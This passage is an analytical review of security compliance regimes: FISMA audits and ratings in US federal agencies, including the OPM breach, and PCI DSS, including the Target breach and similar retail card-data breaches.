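A bigger budget does not necessarily stop audits from displacing security work either. Outside government, most of the executives had growing budgets, but many struggled to hire skilled staff, and senior managers at several firms held back money because they doubted that the security team could use it. If skilled people are scarcer than money, a team cannot easily use the budget it gains through compliance to replace the hours an audit takes. One US federal executive, responsible for several hundred systems, described an audit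 cycle that began in January, produced a report in November and left just enough time to agree on corrections before the next cycle started.

IBM sponsored the study and found most of its participants. Moore and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory. The interviews took place soon after a widely reported breach at the health insurer Anthem, when boards were unusually willing to spend. The interviews show how executives argue for money, but not whether the projects that received it prevented breaches.

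### Evidence that would decide between them

Researchers could test whether an audit displaces security work by recording how quickly a team patches machines outside the audit's scope in the weeks before the assessor arrives. If patching slows down, the audit is displacing work, and if it speeds up, the preparation is probably helping. Surveys of compliance hours can't distinguish the two, because compliance takes time whether it displaces other security work or supports it. Organisations face audits at different times of year, so researchers could use those with no audit due as a baseline.

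Where a rule applies only to firms above a certain size, researchers could similarly compare security spending at firms just above and just below the threshold. If compliance helps security teams get larger budgets, the regulated firms should spend more on security even after subtracting the cost of assessors and paperwork.

Firms tend to invest in security after an attack, and researchers must also allow for this when testing whether either effect changes the number of breaches. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues addressed this problem in survey data from Israeli firms by using an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many precautions a firm takes but has no other influence on whether it suffers an attack. A regulator could create such a factor by choosing at random which organisations to audit first.

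If preparing for audits had displaced security work, states should have done more of that work once the reforms that followed GAO's 2020 report reduced their burden. By February 2026 the agencies had carried out 11 of the report's 12 recommendations. The FBI and the Social Security Administration had removed many of the differences in their rules, and the IRS had begun to consider whether another agency's assessment could replace its own. GAO concluded only that the changes may have reduced the burden. It did not report how many hours states saved or what their staff did with them.

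Any such study would also need to measure how much security work each organisation did before the rule was introduced. Otherwise, losses at careful firms and gains at negligent ones could cancel out, and the average would show no effect.

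## FISMA: security plans, report cards and breaches in US federal agencies

US federal agencies have been subject to FISMA since 2002, and inspectors have published findings about them almost every year. This record makes it possible to compare agencies' paperwork with the problems inspectors reported and what intruders later did.

### How an agency approves a system

FISMA requires every agency to run a security programme with eight components. GAO's *Federal Information Security* (2013) lists them as risk assessments, policies, security plans for individual systems, training, testing at least once a year, a process for fixing weaknesses, incident response, and plans to keep operations running. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the detailed standards, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, oversees the agencies.

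Agencies do most of the work one system at a time. An agency with a payroll database, for example, first enters it in an inventory. It then rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would each cause as low, moderate or high. The highest rating sets the system's category, so a database rated moderate, moderate and low is a moderate system. The category determines the starting list of controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. In the current edition, the list for a moderate system has 287 entries, and the agency may tailor it if it records its reasons.

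The agency describes its controls in a security plan. Under the original process, an evaluator tested the controls (certification). A senior official then read the results and, if the remaining risk seemed acceptable, signed an authorisation for the system to operate (accreditation). The agency kept a dated list of weaknesses to fix and repeated the process at least every three years.

Each year the agency reported to OMB and Congress. Its inspector general, an auditor inside the agency but independent of its management, evaluated the programme separately. The House Government Reform Committee converted the results into letter grades. FISMA imposes no fines, so for most agencies the main consequence of failure was a bad grade and the hearing and press coverage that followed.

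### The report cards and their critics

In March 2006 the committee gave the government as a whole a D+. *Feds Again Flunk Network Security* (Mark, 2006) reports that 13 of 24 agencies got a D or an F, and that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) got its third F in a row.

Some security specialists thought the grades measured the wrong thing. Bruce Brody, who had recently left a security post at the Energy Department, said in Government Executive's *FISMA Fizzles* that agencies could "cook the grades". Certification and accreditation counted heavily toward the grade, so an agency could improve its grade by hiring a contractor to produce the documents for one system after another. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security research organisation, said that contractors reused generic text from report to report and that 90% of the money was wasted. He gave no calculation for that figure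 and accepted that the reports involved some real vulnerability testing.

The system-by-system approach also affected repairs. Brody said most agencies fixed the hole a test had found without checking whether other systems had it, because the grading did not reward them for looking. The Transportation Department's former chief information officer said the department had low scores for years while it worked out how to remove duplication across its systems.

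These are the views of a few insiders, but GAO had already found evidence for part of their complaint. In June 2004 it reported that agencies were accrediting systems despite outdated risk assessments, and that officials had authorised some systems without real documentation of the risk.

Tom Davis, the Virginia Republican who chaired the committee, replied that it was "short-sighted" to see FISMA as a paperwork exercise. He complained that agencies were not doing what the law required, and some of the figures support him. Between 2004 and 2005, the share of systems that agencies reviewed fell from 96% to 84%, and the share of employees and contractors with security training fell from 88% to 81%. Scott Charbo, the chief information officer at DHS, went further and said that a fully compliant agency is a secure one, though his own department could not demonstrate this. Doug Landoll, a security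 manager at a technology company, offered a more modest defence. He told Chickowski, in *2 minutes on … Is FISMA effective?*, that the report cards made people accountable and led to bigger budgets.

Both sides could be right about different agencies. An agency that skipped its annual reviews was plainly failing to implement the law. An agency that signed accreditations based on old risk assessments was also failing, since FISMA requires periodic assessments, but its grade could still rise. Much of the dispute was therefore about what OMB chose to count. In *Information Security* (2005), GAO recommended that inspectors general report on the quality of processes such as the annual reviews. OMB changed its instructions accordingly for fiscal year 2009.

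GAO found that in fiscal 2012, 18 of the 24 major agencies had fully established a programme for managing risk and 22 had a full training programme, but 23 still had weaknesses in the controls that limit or detect access to their computers. GAO concluded that the official metrics still focused mainly on compliance rather than on whether controls worked.

### Continuous scoring at the State Department

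The best-known attempt to replace the paper reviews came from John Streufert, then the State Department's chief information security officer. Streufert told a House subcommittee in March 2010 that the department had spent $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages of certification and accreditation documents for about 150 systems. That was about $1,400 a page, or nearly $900,000 a system. A review every three years is also of little use for tracking flaws that suppliers have just announced.

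Streufert's alternative was iPost, a program that collected data from automated scans of the department's Windows computers and turned it into points, with more points meaning more risk. For vulnerabilities, it started from CVSS, a standard score from 0 to 10 for how severe a vulnerability is, and applied this formula:

points = CVSS³ ÷ 100

A flaw with the maximum score of 10 therefore added 10 points, and a flaw with a score of 5 added 1.25. One of the worst flaws counted as much as eight middling ones, so administrators had a reason to fix the worst first. Computers also gained points for missing patches, unsafe settings and old antivirus files. Failing to report to the scanners added points too, so a site could not improve its score by leaving machines out of the scan.

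iPost averaged the points over each site's computers and gave the site a letter grade. Local administrators could see the grade alongside a list of the problems that contributed most to it. In the year to July 2009 the average score fell by nearly 90% at overseas sites and by 89% at domestic ones.

GAO's 2011 review of iPost found that the scores covered Windows computers but not other network equipment, such as routers and switches. The ten scored components included several important controls but left out others. State also could not show how far the scores reflected the threats it faced or the harm a compromise would do. A missing patch might therefore add the same points for a computer in a reception area as for one holding sensitive diplomatic files.

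Even so, the fall in the scores is better evidence of improved security than a rising report-card grade, because an administrator usually had to repair a computer to lower the score, while an agency could raise its grade by buying documents. In November 2014 the department shut down parts of its unclassified email system after an intrusion, but one breach five years later does not show that the scoring had failed.

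### The Office of Personnel Management breach

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps personnel records for the federal government, announced that intruders had copied the files of about 4.2 million current and former employees. It then found that they had also taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The background records were the most sensitive, because applicants for security clearances must describe their debts, drug use and foreign contacts.

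OPM's inspector general had reported serious weaknesses in the agency's security management since 2007. An audit in November 2014 found that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without valid authorisation. OPM had no complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices, and none of its 47 major applications required staff to log in with a government smart card. The inspector general recommended that OPM consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but OPM kept them running.

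In the same audit, the inspector general downgraded the problem with security management from a "material weakness" to the less serious "significant deficiency" because OPM was reorganising the responsible staff. By then the intruders had been on the network for six months and had copied the background investigations.

The House Oversight Committee reconstructed the attack in a 2016 report. In March 2014 DHS warned OPM about an intruder who was copying manuals and other information about its systems. OPM watched this intruder for two months and expelled it in May. Earlier that month, a second intruder had logged in with a username and password stolen from KeyPoint, a background-check contractor, and installed software to maintain its access, which OPM missed. The second intruder took background investigation files in the summer, personnel records in December and fingerprints in March 2015.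 OPM discovered the intrusion in April 2015.

The rules did cover the way the intruder got in. In 2011, OMB had told agencies to require smart cards for access to their networks and systems, and a stolen password alone would not have met that requirement. The House committee concluded that controls already required could have delayed or even prevented the theft. "Prevented" may be too strong, because smart cards alone would not have removed an intruder who was already inside.

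Other requirements were less relevant to the breach. A valid authorisation would not have stopped the intruder if the system still accepted a password alone. Many members of Congress asked about encrypting the stored data, but the DHS official Andy Ozment said this would not have helped either, because the intruder had valid login details.

OPM ignored the rule that mattered most, but so did many other agencies, and the FISMA regime allowed it. The requirement was clear, the evidence was accurate and the inspector general was independent, but seven years of adverse findings did not force anyone to fix the problems or turn off a system.

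In June 2015 the White House gave agencies 30 days to tighten a short list of controls. By the end of July, civilian agencies had raised the share of users who logged in with smart cards or similarly strong methods from 42% to 72%. The figures are self-reported and cover one control, but the 2011 memo had produced much less in four years, which suggests that agencies could have moved faster.

### The 2014 rewrite and automated monitoring

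President Obama signed a new version of FISMA in December 2014, the same month that the intruder at OPM took the personnel records. The law gave DHS a formal role in running federal cybersecurity, including the power to issue binding operational directives. It also required agencies to tell Congress about major incidents within seven days and kept the annual evaluations by inspectors general. In December 2024, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs backed a further rewrite in *Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2023* (2024), and the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability backed another in *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2024* (2024). Neither bill passed before that Congress ended.

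The State Department's experiment influenced Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a wider programme that DHS set up in 2012, the year Streufert moved there to work on it. CDM gives agencies tools that find the devices on their networks, check them for vulnerabilities and unsafe settings, and send the results to a dashboard.

In June 2025 GAO found that the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme had met two of its four goals. In a survey, 22 of 23 agencies said it helped reduce their exposure to vulnerabilities and unsafe settings, and it had also improved their ability to respond to incidents. But 21 of the 23 had not fully implemented its tools for network security and data protection. CDM was also supposed to reduce the work of FISMA reporting. Four agencies said it had helped automate their reports, while seven said they had to correct errors in the data by hand.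 All four of GAO's recommendations were still open in May 2026.

Monitoring helps only if someone reviews the results. In June 2026 GAO examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of the systems. Most of the agencies had a monitoring plan but did not always review the reports their cloud providers sent, which an assessor who asked only for the plan would have missed.

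### Replacing the logging mandate

Investigators depend on logs, which record who connected to a system and what they did. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network-management product that many agencies used, and nobody noticed for about nine months. OMB responded in August 2021 with memo M-21-31, which set four levels of logging and told agencies to reach the highest by August 2023. The memo required agencies to keep most logs readily accessible for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18.

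Twenty of 23 agencies missed the deadline for meeting cyber event logging requirements, according to GAO figures in Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). They cited a lack of staff, technical problems and limits on sharing threat information. OMB withdrew the requirements in May 2026 and replaced them with memo M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. In the memo, OMB director Vought (2026) credits the old rules with improving agencies' basic capabilities but says that storing vast quantities of data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

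The new memo asks agencies to concentrate on using logs to spot suspicious activity as it happens and to reconstruct attacks afterwards. Agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. CISA published the accompanying technical guidance in August 2026. Agencies must reach Level 1 of a new maturity scale within 120 days of that publication, Level 2 within 180 and Level 3 within 320, or around the middle of 2027. Level 4 has no deadline.

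The memo gives conflicting requirements for how long logs must stay searchable. The baseline is six months, but Level 3 requires only three, and only Level 4 requires six. An agency could therefore meet every dated target on the scale and still fall short of the baseline.

The percentages also allow larger gaps in logging than they seem to. At Level 3, labeled "Advanced" in the memo, at least 90% of a system's equipment must appear in the inventory, and usable logs must exist for at least 90% of the equipment in that inventory. Usable logs could therefore cover only 81% of the equipment (90% × 90%), leaving nearly a fifth without them. At Level 1, the minimums are 70% and 50%, so coverage could be as low as 35%.

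Keeping logs for less time also makes long intrusions harder to investigate. Investigators at OPM found traces of the first intruder from July 2012, about 20 months before the discovery, but gaps in the logs kept them from establishing everything the intruder had taken. A year of logs would have missed the first eight months of that intrusion, while the 30 months required by M-21-31 would have covered all of it. However, the longer requirement helps only if agencies follow it. Whether lowering it was worthwhile depends on how many agencies meet the new requirement, and the first results are not due until the end of 2026.

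CISA's guidance addresses the difference between having logs and being able to use them. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) explains that logs can be useless if they arrive late, lack details or carry unreliable times. The guidance includes a checklist for testing whether a logging plan works in practice. The State Department showed the value of usable logs in 2023, when it was the first victim to notice an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. It had paid for more detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual mailbox access.

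### The newest inspector-general ratings

Inspectors general now place each agency on a five-level scale: ad hoc, defined, consistently implemented, managed and measurable, and optimised. A programme normally has to reach the fourth level to count as effective. An agency at the third level follows its policies consistently but does not measure their performance well enough, so it is normally rated "not effective" overall, the same as an agency with hardly any policies.

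GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (January 2024) reported that inspectors general had rated information security programmes ineffective at 15 of 23 large civilian agencies for fiscal 2022. The *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024), from the inspectors general's council, CIGIE, found that the share of all agencies with effective programmes was stable at 60%, which suggests that small agencies do better.

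More recent ratings vary widely. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general put the agency at the fourth level for fiscal 2025. The inspector general of USAID, the foreign aid agency, rated its programme effective up to 14 April 2025. The health department failed for the sixth year running, according to HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services' Compliance*. Auditors found the Department of Veterans Affairs deficient in seven areas, but the department disputes the result, according to FedScoop's *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees*. FedScoop also reports that the Small Business Administration fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas but earned the top rating in the tenth, incident response.

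The latest findings, from autumn 2026, are no better. A watchdog rated the Internal Revenue Service's cybersecurity program "not effective" for fiscal 2026 despite improvements (Bracken 2026, *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's inspector general found that the bureau had not consistently implemented FISMA measures, though the bureau's chief information officer said the review ignored significant improvements (Bracken 2026, *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*).

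These verdicts combine different kinds of evidence. At the IRS, six of seven sampled systems had critical vulnerabilities that an attacker could use and that staff had not fixed within the required 30 days, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report*. By contrast, several of the ten recommendations to the health department concern policies, role definitions and staff-skills assessments, although others call for faster repairs and tighter control of privileged accounts. Some of GAO's own recommendations also concern paperwork. Its *Information Security*, a running list of open recommendations, includes six from November 2026 for the agriculture and commerce departments to document something or update a plan.

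### Whether the ratings track breaches

If the ratings measured security well, highly rated agencies should suffer fewer or less serious breaches. The government-wide figures look encouraging at first. The table combines incident counts from GAO with ratings from GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance to Increase Rating Consistency* (2022) and FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*.

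| Fiscal year | Large civilian agencies rated effective, out of 23 | Incidents federal agencies reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 30,819 |
| 2021 | 5 | 32,543 |
| 2022 | 8 | 30,659 |

Incidents rose when fewer agencies were rated effective and fell when more were, but three years are too few to establish a pattern. Better monitoring can also inflate the counts, and the counts differ between reports. Agencies reported 32,211 incidents in fiscal 2023, up 9.9% from the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *Latest FISMA Report Shows Increase in Cyber Incident Reports in FY 2023*. That implies about 29,300 incidents in fiscal 2022, some 1,350 fewer than in the table, a difference nearly as large as the changes from year to year. Most of the incidents were minor.

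Major incidents matter more, but they are too rare to show whether agencies rated ineffective have more of them. Civilian agencies had three in fiscal 2022, at the agriculture, education and treasury departments. Even if all three departments had been rated ineffective, chance could easily explain it, because 15 of 23 agencies got that rating and three picked at random would all have it about 26% of the time (15/23 × 14/22 × 13/21).

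Some serious intrusions also begin outside the agency. The attackers who read State and Commerce department email in 2023 exploited a weakness at Microsoft, and the SolarWinds attackers got in through a supplier's software update. An agency's rating may be some guide to how quickly it would detect such intruders, but little guide to whether they would get in.

In 2022 GAO found that inspectors general applied unclear guidance inconsistently, and that rating agencies only as "effective" or "not effective" concealed large differences between them. OMB rejected GAO's recommendations, partly because it wanted inspectors general to have flexibility. The number of agencies that the White House rated as "managing risk" rose from 33 in fiscal 2017 to 62 and then 72, according to PubKGroup's *Government's Annual Cyber Report Shows Improvements Across the Board*. Over about the same period, the share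 of large agencies that inspectors general rated effective stayed between 22% and 30%. The two groups of agencies differ, but the two ratings are probably not both good measures of the same thing.

Officials at all 24 major agencies told GAO that FISMA had made their security programmes more effective, and those at 14 said it had done so to a great extent. They were judging programmes they run themselves, but many also criticise the FISMA metrics, so they were not simply defending the law.

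Investigating individual breaches in detail, as the House committee did at OPM, would reveal more than another year of ratings. GAO plans to examine a summer 2026 hack of a DHS information network (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*), and a Treasury system has also been breached (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). For each breach, investigators could check whether the inspector general had already reported the weakness that the intruder used. Inspectors can also look for such weaknesses by attacking a system themselves. The National Archives' inspector general did so in its fiscal 2026 FISMA audit and found vulnerabilities that led to a separate warning to managers (NARA OIG, *Management Alert*).

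## PCI DSS and the breach of Target after it was certified

Unlike FISMA, which carries no fines, the payment card industry's rules rest on private contracts that impose financial penalties for failure. The best-known failure of these rules is the theft of card data from Target. Intruders entered Target's network on 12 November 2013, at most about ten weeks after the company was certified.

### Who writes the standard and how it binds a shop

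The first version of PCI DSS dates from 2004. In 2006, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council to set the industry's security standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*. The Council writes the requirements but does not enforce them. Its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (June 2024) leaves card companies and banks to decide who must comply and who must prove it.

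A shop that takes cards does so through an acquirer, the bank that passes its transactions to the card networks. According to Visa's *PCI DSS compliance*, the acquirer must ensure that its merchants comply, and each merchant must stay fully compliant "at all times". If a merchant falls short, Visa can charge the acquirer a penalty. Visa may waive the penalty if a forensic investigation finds no evidence that the merchant was non-compliant before or during a breach, so a lot of money can depend on the findings.

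The standard groups its rules under twelve headings. The table lists them and shows how many firms met every rule under each heading when assessors checked them partway through the annual cycle in 2023. The figures come from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, which pools the results of six assessment companies.

| Requirement | Firms fully meeting it, 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1. Control network traffic, for example with firewalls | 74.6% |
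| 2. Configure systems securely | 58.7% |
| 3. Protect stored card data | 74.6% |
| 4. Encrypt card data sent over public networks | 90.5% |
| 5. Protect systems from malicious software | 79.4% |
| 6. Develop and maintain secure software | 52.4% |
| 7. Restrict access to people who need it | 87.3% |
| 8. Identify users and check their logins | 57.1% |
| 9. Restrict physical access | 85.7% |
| 10. Log and monitor access | 60.3% |
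| 11. Test security regularly | 47.6% |
| 12. Maintain security policies and programmes | 63.5% |

These headings cover hundreds of detailed rules. Some are unambiguous, such as the rule that a merchant may not keep the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe or its security code once the bank has authorised the payment, even in encrypted form. Others, such as the duty to monitor access, depend on how well someone does the work.

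### Drawing the boundary

The rules apply to the card-data environment, meaning the machines, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data, and any machine with unrestricted connections to them. They also apply to anything else that could affect the data's security. A firm can reduce what the rules cover by separating the part of its network that handles card data from the rest, which is called segmentation. The Council recommends segmentation but doesn't require it. Without it, the rules cover the whole network.

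A firm can leave a machine out of scope only if an attacker who controlled it still couldn't affect the security of card data. The firm draws the boundary and the assessor confirms it. A large retailer has good reason to draw it tightly, because machines outside the boundary don't have to meet the standard or be shown to the assessor.

Suppliers can also fall outside a merchant's assessment. The merchant must monitor whether suppliers that could affect its card data comply with the standard, but it can pass even if they don't comply. The exception is a supplier that carries out one of the requirements on the merchant's behalf, such as managing its firewalls.

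### Who has to prove compliance

How a merchant must prove compliance depends mainly on its size. Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* sets four levels. A merchant with more than six million Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year is at Level 1 and needs a full annual assessment, called a Report on Compliance. An outside assessor approved by the Council can sign the accompanying attestation, but so can a certified employee or, unless the law forbids it, one of the merchant's own executives.

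Level 2 merchants, with between one and six million transactions, complete a self-assessment questionnaire. For some versions, they must also use a qualified assessor, who may be an employee. Smaller merchants have the same duty to comply as Target and have a questionnaire too, but Mastercard does not require them to validate their compliance. It requires only that their acquirer has a programme for managing the risk.

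Visa excuses some US merchants from verifying PCI DSS compliance if at least 75% of their transactions go through chip terminals, or through approved systems that encrypt card numbers or replace them with substitutes. Data stolen from these transactions is harder to use, so the risk is lower.

### What version 4 changed

The PCI Security Standards Council published version 4.0 in March 2022. The Council's *Coffee with the Council Podcast* reports 64 new requirements, 51 of which took effect only on 31 March 2025. A limited revision in June 2024 neither added nor deleted any requirements, according to the Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. Version 4.0 also lets a firm meet many of the standard's objectives with controls it designs itself, if it can show an assessor that they work.

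Young (2024), in *Your Journey Through Key New PCI DSS v4.x Requirements*, highlights automated log reviews, protection against phishing emails and controls on payment-page scripts. These scripts are small programs, often supplied by other companies for analytics or advertising, that run in the customer's browser. An attacker who alters one can copy card numbers as customers type them. Merchants must now keep a list of these scripts, with a reason for each, and receive an alert if anyone changes them.

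The standard can be slow to change, as with its rules on scripts. Verizon describes a 2018 script attack on an airline that affected 380,000 transactions. The rules aimed at such attacks became mandatory more than six years later.

### How many firms stay compliant

A merchant has to comply with PCI DSS all year but is formally assessed only once a year. Verizon estimates how many firms stay compliant between annual assessments by using interim assessments, which assessors carry out some months before the annual one. Nearly all the firms in its data had passed an earlier annual assessment, but in 2023 only 14.3% of them still met every requirement.

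The figure was 55.4% in 2016, 27.9% in 2019, 43.4% in 2020 and 32.4% in 2022. Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019) puts it at 11.1% in 2012 and says that in 2004 the industry expected firms to achieve lasting compliance within about five years.

The 2023 figure should be treated with caution. Verizon's data cover 29,120 checks in 2023 and 15,680 in 2022, and its percentages are consistent with samples of roughly 65 firms in 2023 and 35 in 2022. If so, 14.3% represents nine firms. Even if the 2023 sample were random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 25%, and Verizon warns that its sample may not be representative. Verizon also suggests that preparing for version 4 took time away from maintaining existing controls.

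Most of the shortfalls were small. On average, firms failed 4.5% of the checks, or about 20 out of 448 per firm. The failures also seem to cluster in the same firms. If lapses under the twelve headings were unrelated, only about 1% of firms would have met all twelve, but 14% did. Compliance was among the weakest for the rule requiring an inventory of the systems in scope, where firms failed a quarter of the checks. A firm without a reliable inventory can't be sure that it has applied the other rules everywhere.

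### How the intruders got into Target

Most public information about the Target breach comes from two documents from March 2014. In one, Senate Commerce Committee staff reconstructed the attack from press reports and outside experts' analyses, without the company's forensic findings. In the other, *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, Target's chief financial officer, Mulligan (2014), said that the company had met about 300 requirements when it was certified in September 2013.

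At about that time, criminals sent emails containing malware to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that used Target's network for billing and project management. The malware probably recorded the contractor's password. Investigators told the journalist Brian Krebs that Fazio relied on a free anti-malware program that did not scan in real time.

PCI DSS did not cover this first failure. Fazio did not handle card payments, and an assessor examining Target's payment systems had no reason to inspect a refrigeration company's computers. More frequent assessments of Target would not have found the infection either.

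On 12 November the intruders used the stolen login to enter Target's network, probably through its billing system. A former manager said Target rarely asked low-level contractors for two-step login, and the standard's rule on two-step login did not formally apply to the billing system.

### From the billing system to the tills

Neither document establishes how the intruders got from there to the tills. A former member of Target's security team thought the billing portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. Mulligan said the intruders used "higher-level credentials" to move through the system but that Target was still investigating how.

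If control of the billing system was enough to reach the tills, that system was within the standard's scope, at least as the Council now words it, and two-step login was compulsory there. The missing login check would then be a mistake about scope rather than a gap in the rules, and an annual assessment is supposed to catch such mistakes. But the barrier between the billing system and the tills may have been sound in September and weakened by November, or the intruders may have stolen an administrator's password that worked on both sides of it.

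Krebs and the security company Dell SecureWorks suggested that the intruders had used a default account in a management program made by BMC Software. The standard also required firms to change default passwords and remove unneeded accounts. An assessor could have found the account in September if the sampled systems included that program.

Between 15 and 28 November the intruders installed malware on a small number of tills, and by 30 November they had infected most of Target's tills. The malware copied card details from the till's memory just before they were encrypted. The standard required merchants to protect card numbers in storage and on public networks, but neither rule covered data in the till's memory. A merchant can close this gap by encrypting the data inside the card reader. The Council's 2024 text does not require this, but encourages it by greatly reducing the number of rules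 that apply to merchants who use an approved system.

Another rule, which did apply to the tills, required firms to monitor critical system files for unauthorised changes. The Senate staff suggested that Target could have met it by allowing only approved programs to run. After the breach, Target sped up installing such a system on its tills. In September an assessor could have confirmed that monitoring software was running, but not that it would detect the malware the intruders installed two months later.

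Retailers had reason to expect this kind of malware. The basic version sold on criminal forums for about $2,000, and Visa had reportedly warned retailers about this type of attack in April and August 2013.

### The alerts and the removal of the data

Target's security software detected the intruders. Its Symantec antivirus program flagged suspicious activity on a server around 28 November. FireEye, a more specialised detection system, raised urgent alerts on 30 November, when the intruders installed a program for sending out the stolen data. It raised more when they updated the program on 2 and 3 December. FireEye could have deleted the program automatically, but Target had not enabled that function.

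Mulligan said Target's systems logged more than a billion events a day. Software reduced these to a few hundred for human review, and Target's staff opened dozens of cases daily. They evaluated some of the intruders' activity at the time but took no action that stopped it. One FireEye alert had only the generic label "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought reviewers might have dismissed it if the system often raised false alarms.

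PCI DSS required logging and monitoring, and Target did both. An assessor can check that staff review alerts, but not whether they will make the right decision about a particular alert months later. The automated log reviews in version 4 of the standard would have added little, because Target's software had already detected the intrusion among a billion events.

From 2 December, the intruders sent 11 gigabytes of data to outside servers, including one in Russia, over about two weeks. They sent it during the day, when the network was busiest, and passed it through other Target servers first, so the tills did not need a direct connection to the internet. Limiting outgoing connections to a list of approved destinations would probably have blocked the transfer. Whether an assessor should have examined those servers' outgoing connections depends on whether the servers fell within the boundary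 of the assessment.

The Justice Department alerted Target on 12 December. According to Digital Transactions' *Target Passed a PCI Inspection Before Breach*, the company removed the malware from nearly all its tills three days later, but missed 25 that were disconnected at the time and cleaned those on 18 December. Target told the public the next day.

### What the breach cost

The intruders took details of about 40 million payment cards and contact information for up to 70 million people. Target found that at least 12 million people were in both groups, so the breach affected at most 98 million people, not the 110 million that some accounts get by adding the two figures.

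By 1 November 2014 Target had recorded $248 million in breach costs and expected insurers to cover $90 million, for a net cost of $158 million. The $248 million included an allowance for card networks' claims over counterfeit fraud.

Estimates of the fraud itself range from $240 million to $2.2 billion. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, testified that criminals misuse only 2% to 5% of the accounts exposed in large breaches. The Congressional Research Service calculated that, at $300 a card, this rate would mean $240 million to $600 million in fraud from the Target breach. An industry analyst estimated $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion.

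### Which criticism the breach supports

Target's case gives some support to the complaint that PCI DSS omits important protections, because the standard did not cover the contractor's computers or protect card data in a till's memory. The complaint that assessments miss non-compliance is plausible but unproven here. It would apply if the boundary was wrong or the default account already existed when Target was certified in September, but public evidence doesn't establish either.

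Nothing in either document suggests that compliance paperwork displaced better security work at Target. The company had bought detection software that worked, and its security staff had reportedly raised concerns about the payment system before the breach, though the Senate staff could not tell whether the company had acted on them.

The ignored alerts do not fit any of the three complaints well. PCI DSS required monitoring, and the software detected the attack, but people made the wrong decision. Another rule or a more independent assessor would not obviously have changed that decision. Regular practice with simulated intrusions might have, because it teaches a security team which alerts to take seriously.

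### Heartland, Hannaford and Neiman Marcus

Before Target, at least two other companies suffered breaches after passing assessments. Hannaford, a US supermarket chain, disclosed in 2008 that intruders had taken about 4.2 million card numbers as its stores sent them for authorisation. Heartland, which processes payments for merchants, disclosed in 2009 that a breach had exposed 130 million card records. The hacker Albert Gonzalez later pleaded guilty to his part in both attacks.

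Neiman Marcus, a luxury retailer, disclosed its breach a few weeks after Target. It first estimated that malware had exposed 1.1 million cards and later reduced the figure to about 350,000. Its chief information officer told senators that the malware had been hard to detect. The case is weaker evidence about certification than the others, because the company defended itself by citing the quality of its security rather than a recent certificate.

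In all four cases the intruders captured card data while the company was using it, rather than taking it from an old database. This is partly because the card industry's rules had succeeded. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), the record of the 2014 hearing, Richey described a Visa campaign that began in 2006 to stop merchants storing magnetic-stripe data and security codes. By March 2013 all large merchants had confirmed that they no longer kept this data. The ban was simple, assessors could check for violations, and it removed a valuable target. Thieves then concentrated on data in transit, which the standard protected less well. The later switch to chip cards made stolen data harder to use.

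### Was any breached firm compliant?

The card industry's standard reply to cases like these is that the firm was not compliant when the breach happened. Richey told the Senate that Visa had "yet to see" a breach of payment data at a firm that was fully compliant at the time. Verizon made the same claim in 2017 about every payment card breach it had investigated, according to Information Security Buzz. On this view, Target's certificate is irrelevant because Target must have fallen out of compliance by November.

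Visa's *Compliance Validation* separates the duty to comply from the process of proving compliance, a real distinction that the industry can draw on. Verizon conceded in its 2015 report, quoted by Digital Transactions, that a pass proves only that a firm "was able to demonstrate compliance at that moment, for the selected sample".

After a breach, investigators judge whether the firm had been compliant, but by then almost nothing could show that it was. The standard is all or nothing, so breaking one of its hundreds of rules makes a firm non-compliant, even if the lapse had no connection with the attack. Investigators also look much harder than an annual assessor does, and they know which machines to examine.

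Some requirements are so broad that a breach can itself count as a violation. Requirement 5 tells firms to protect their systems from malicious software. If malware on a till proves that a firm failed to do so, then any firm that loses data to malware was non-compliant, whatever precautions it took. An intruder can also create violations by adding an account, installing a program or opening an internet connection that the standard forbids.

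The card networks that judge whether a breached company had complied also have an interest in the outcome. Digital Transactions reported in 2014 that they typically declared a company non-compliant after a breach, which led to fines and a new certification. If a network found that the company had complied, it would have lost the fine and cast doubt on the standard it helped to write. Visa's waiver shows that such a finding is possible in principle, but Richey's testimony implies that Visa had never made one.

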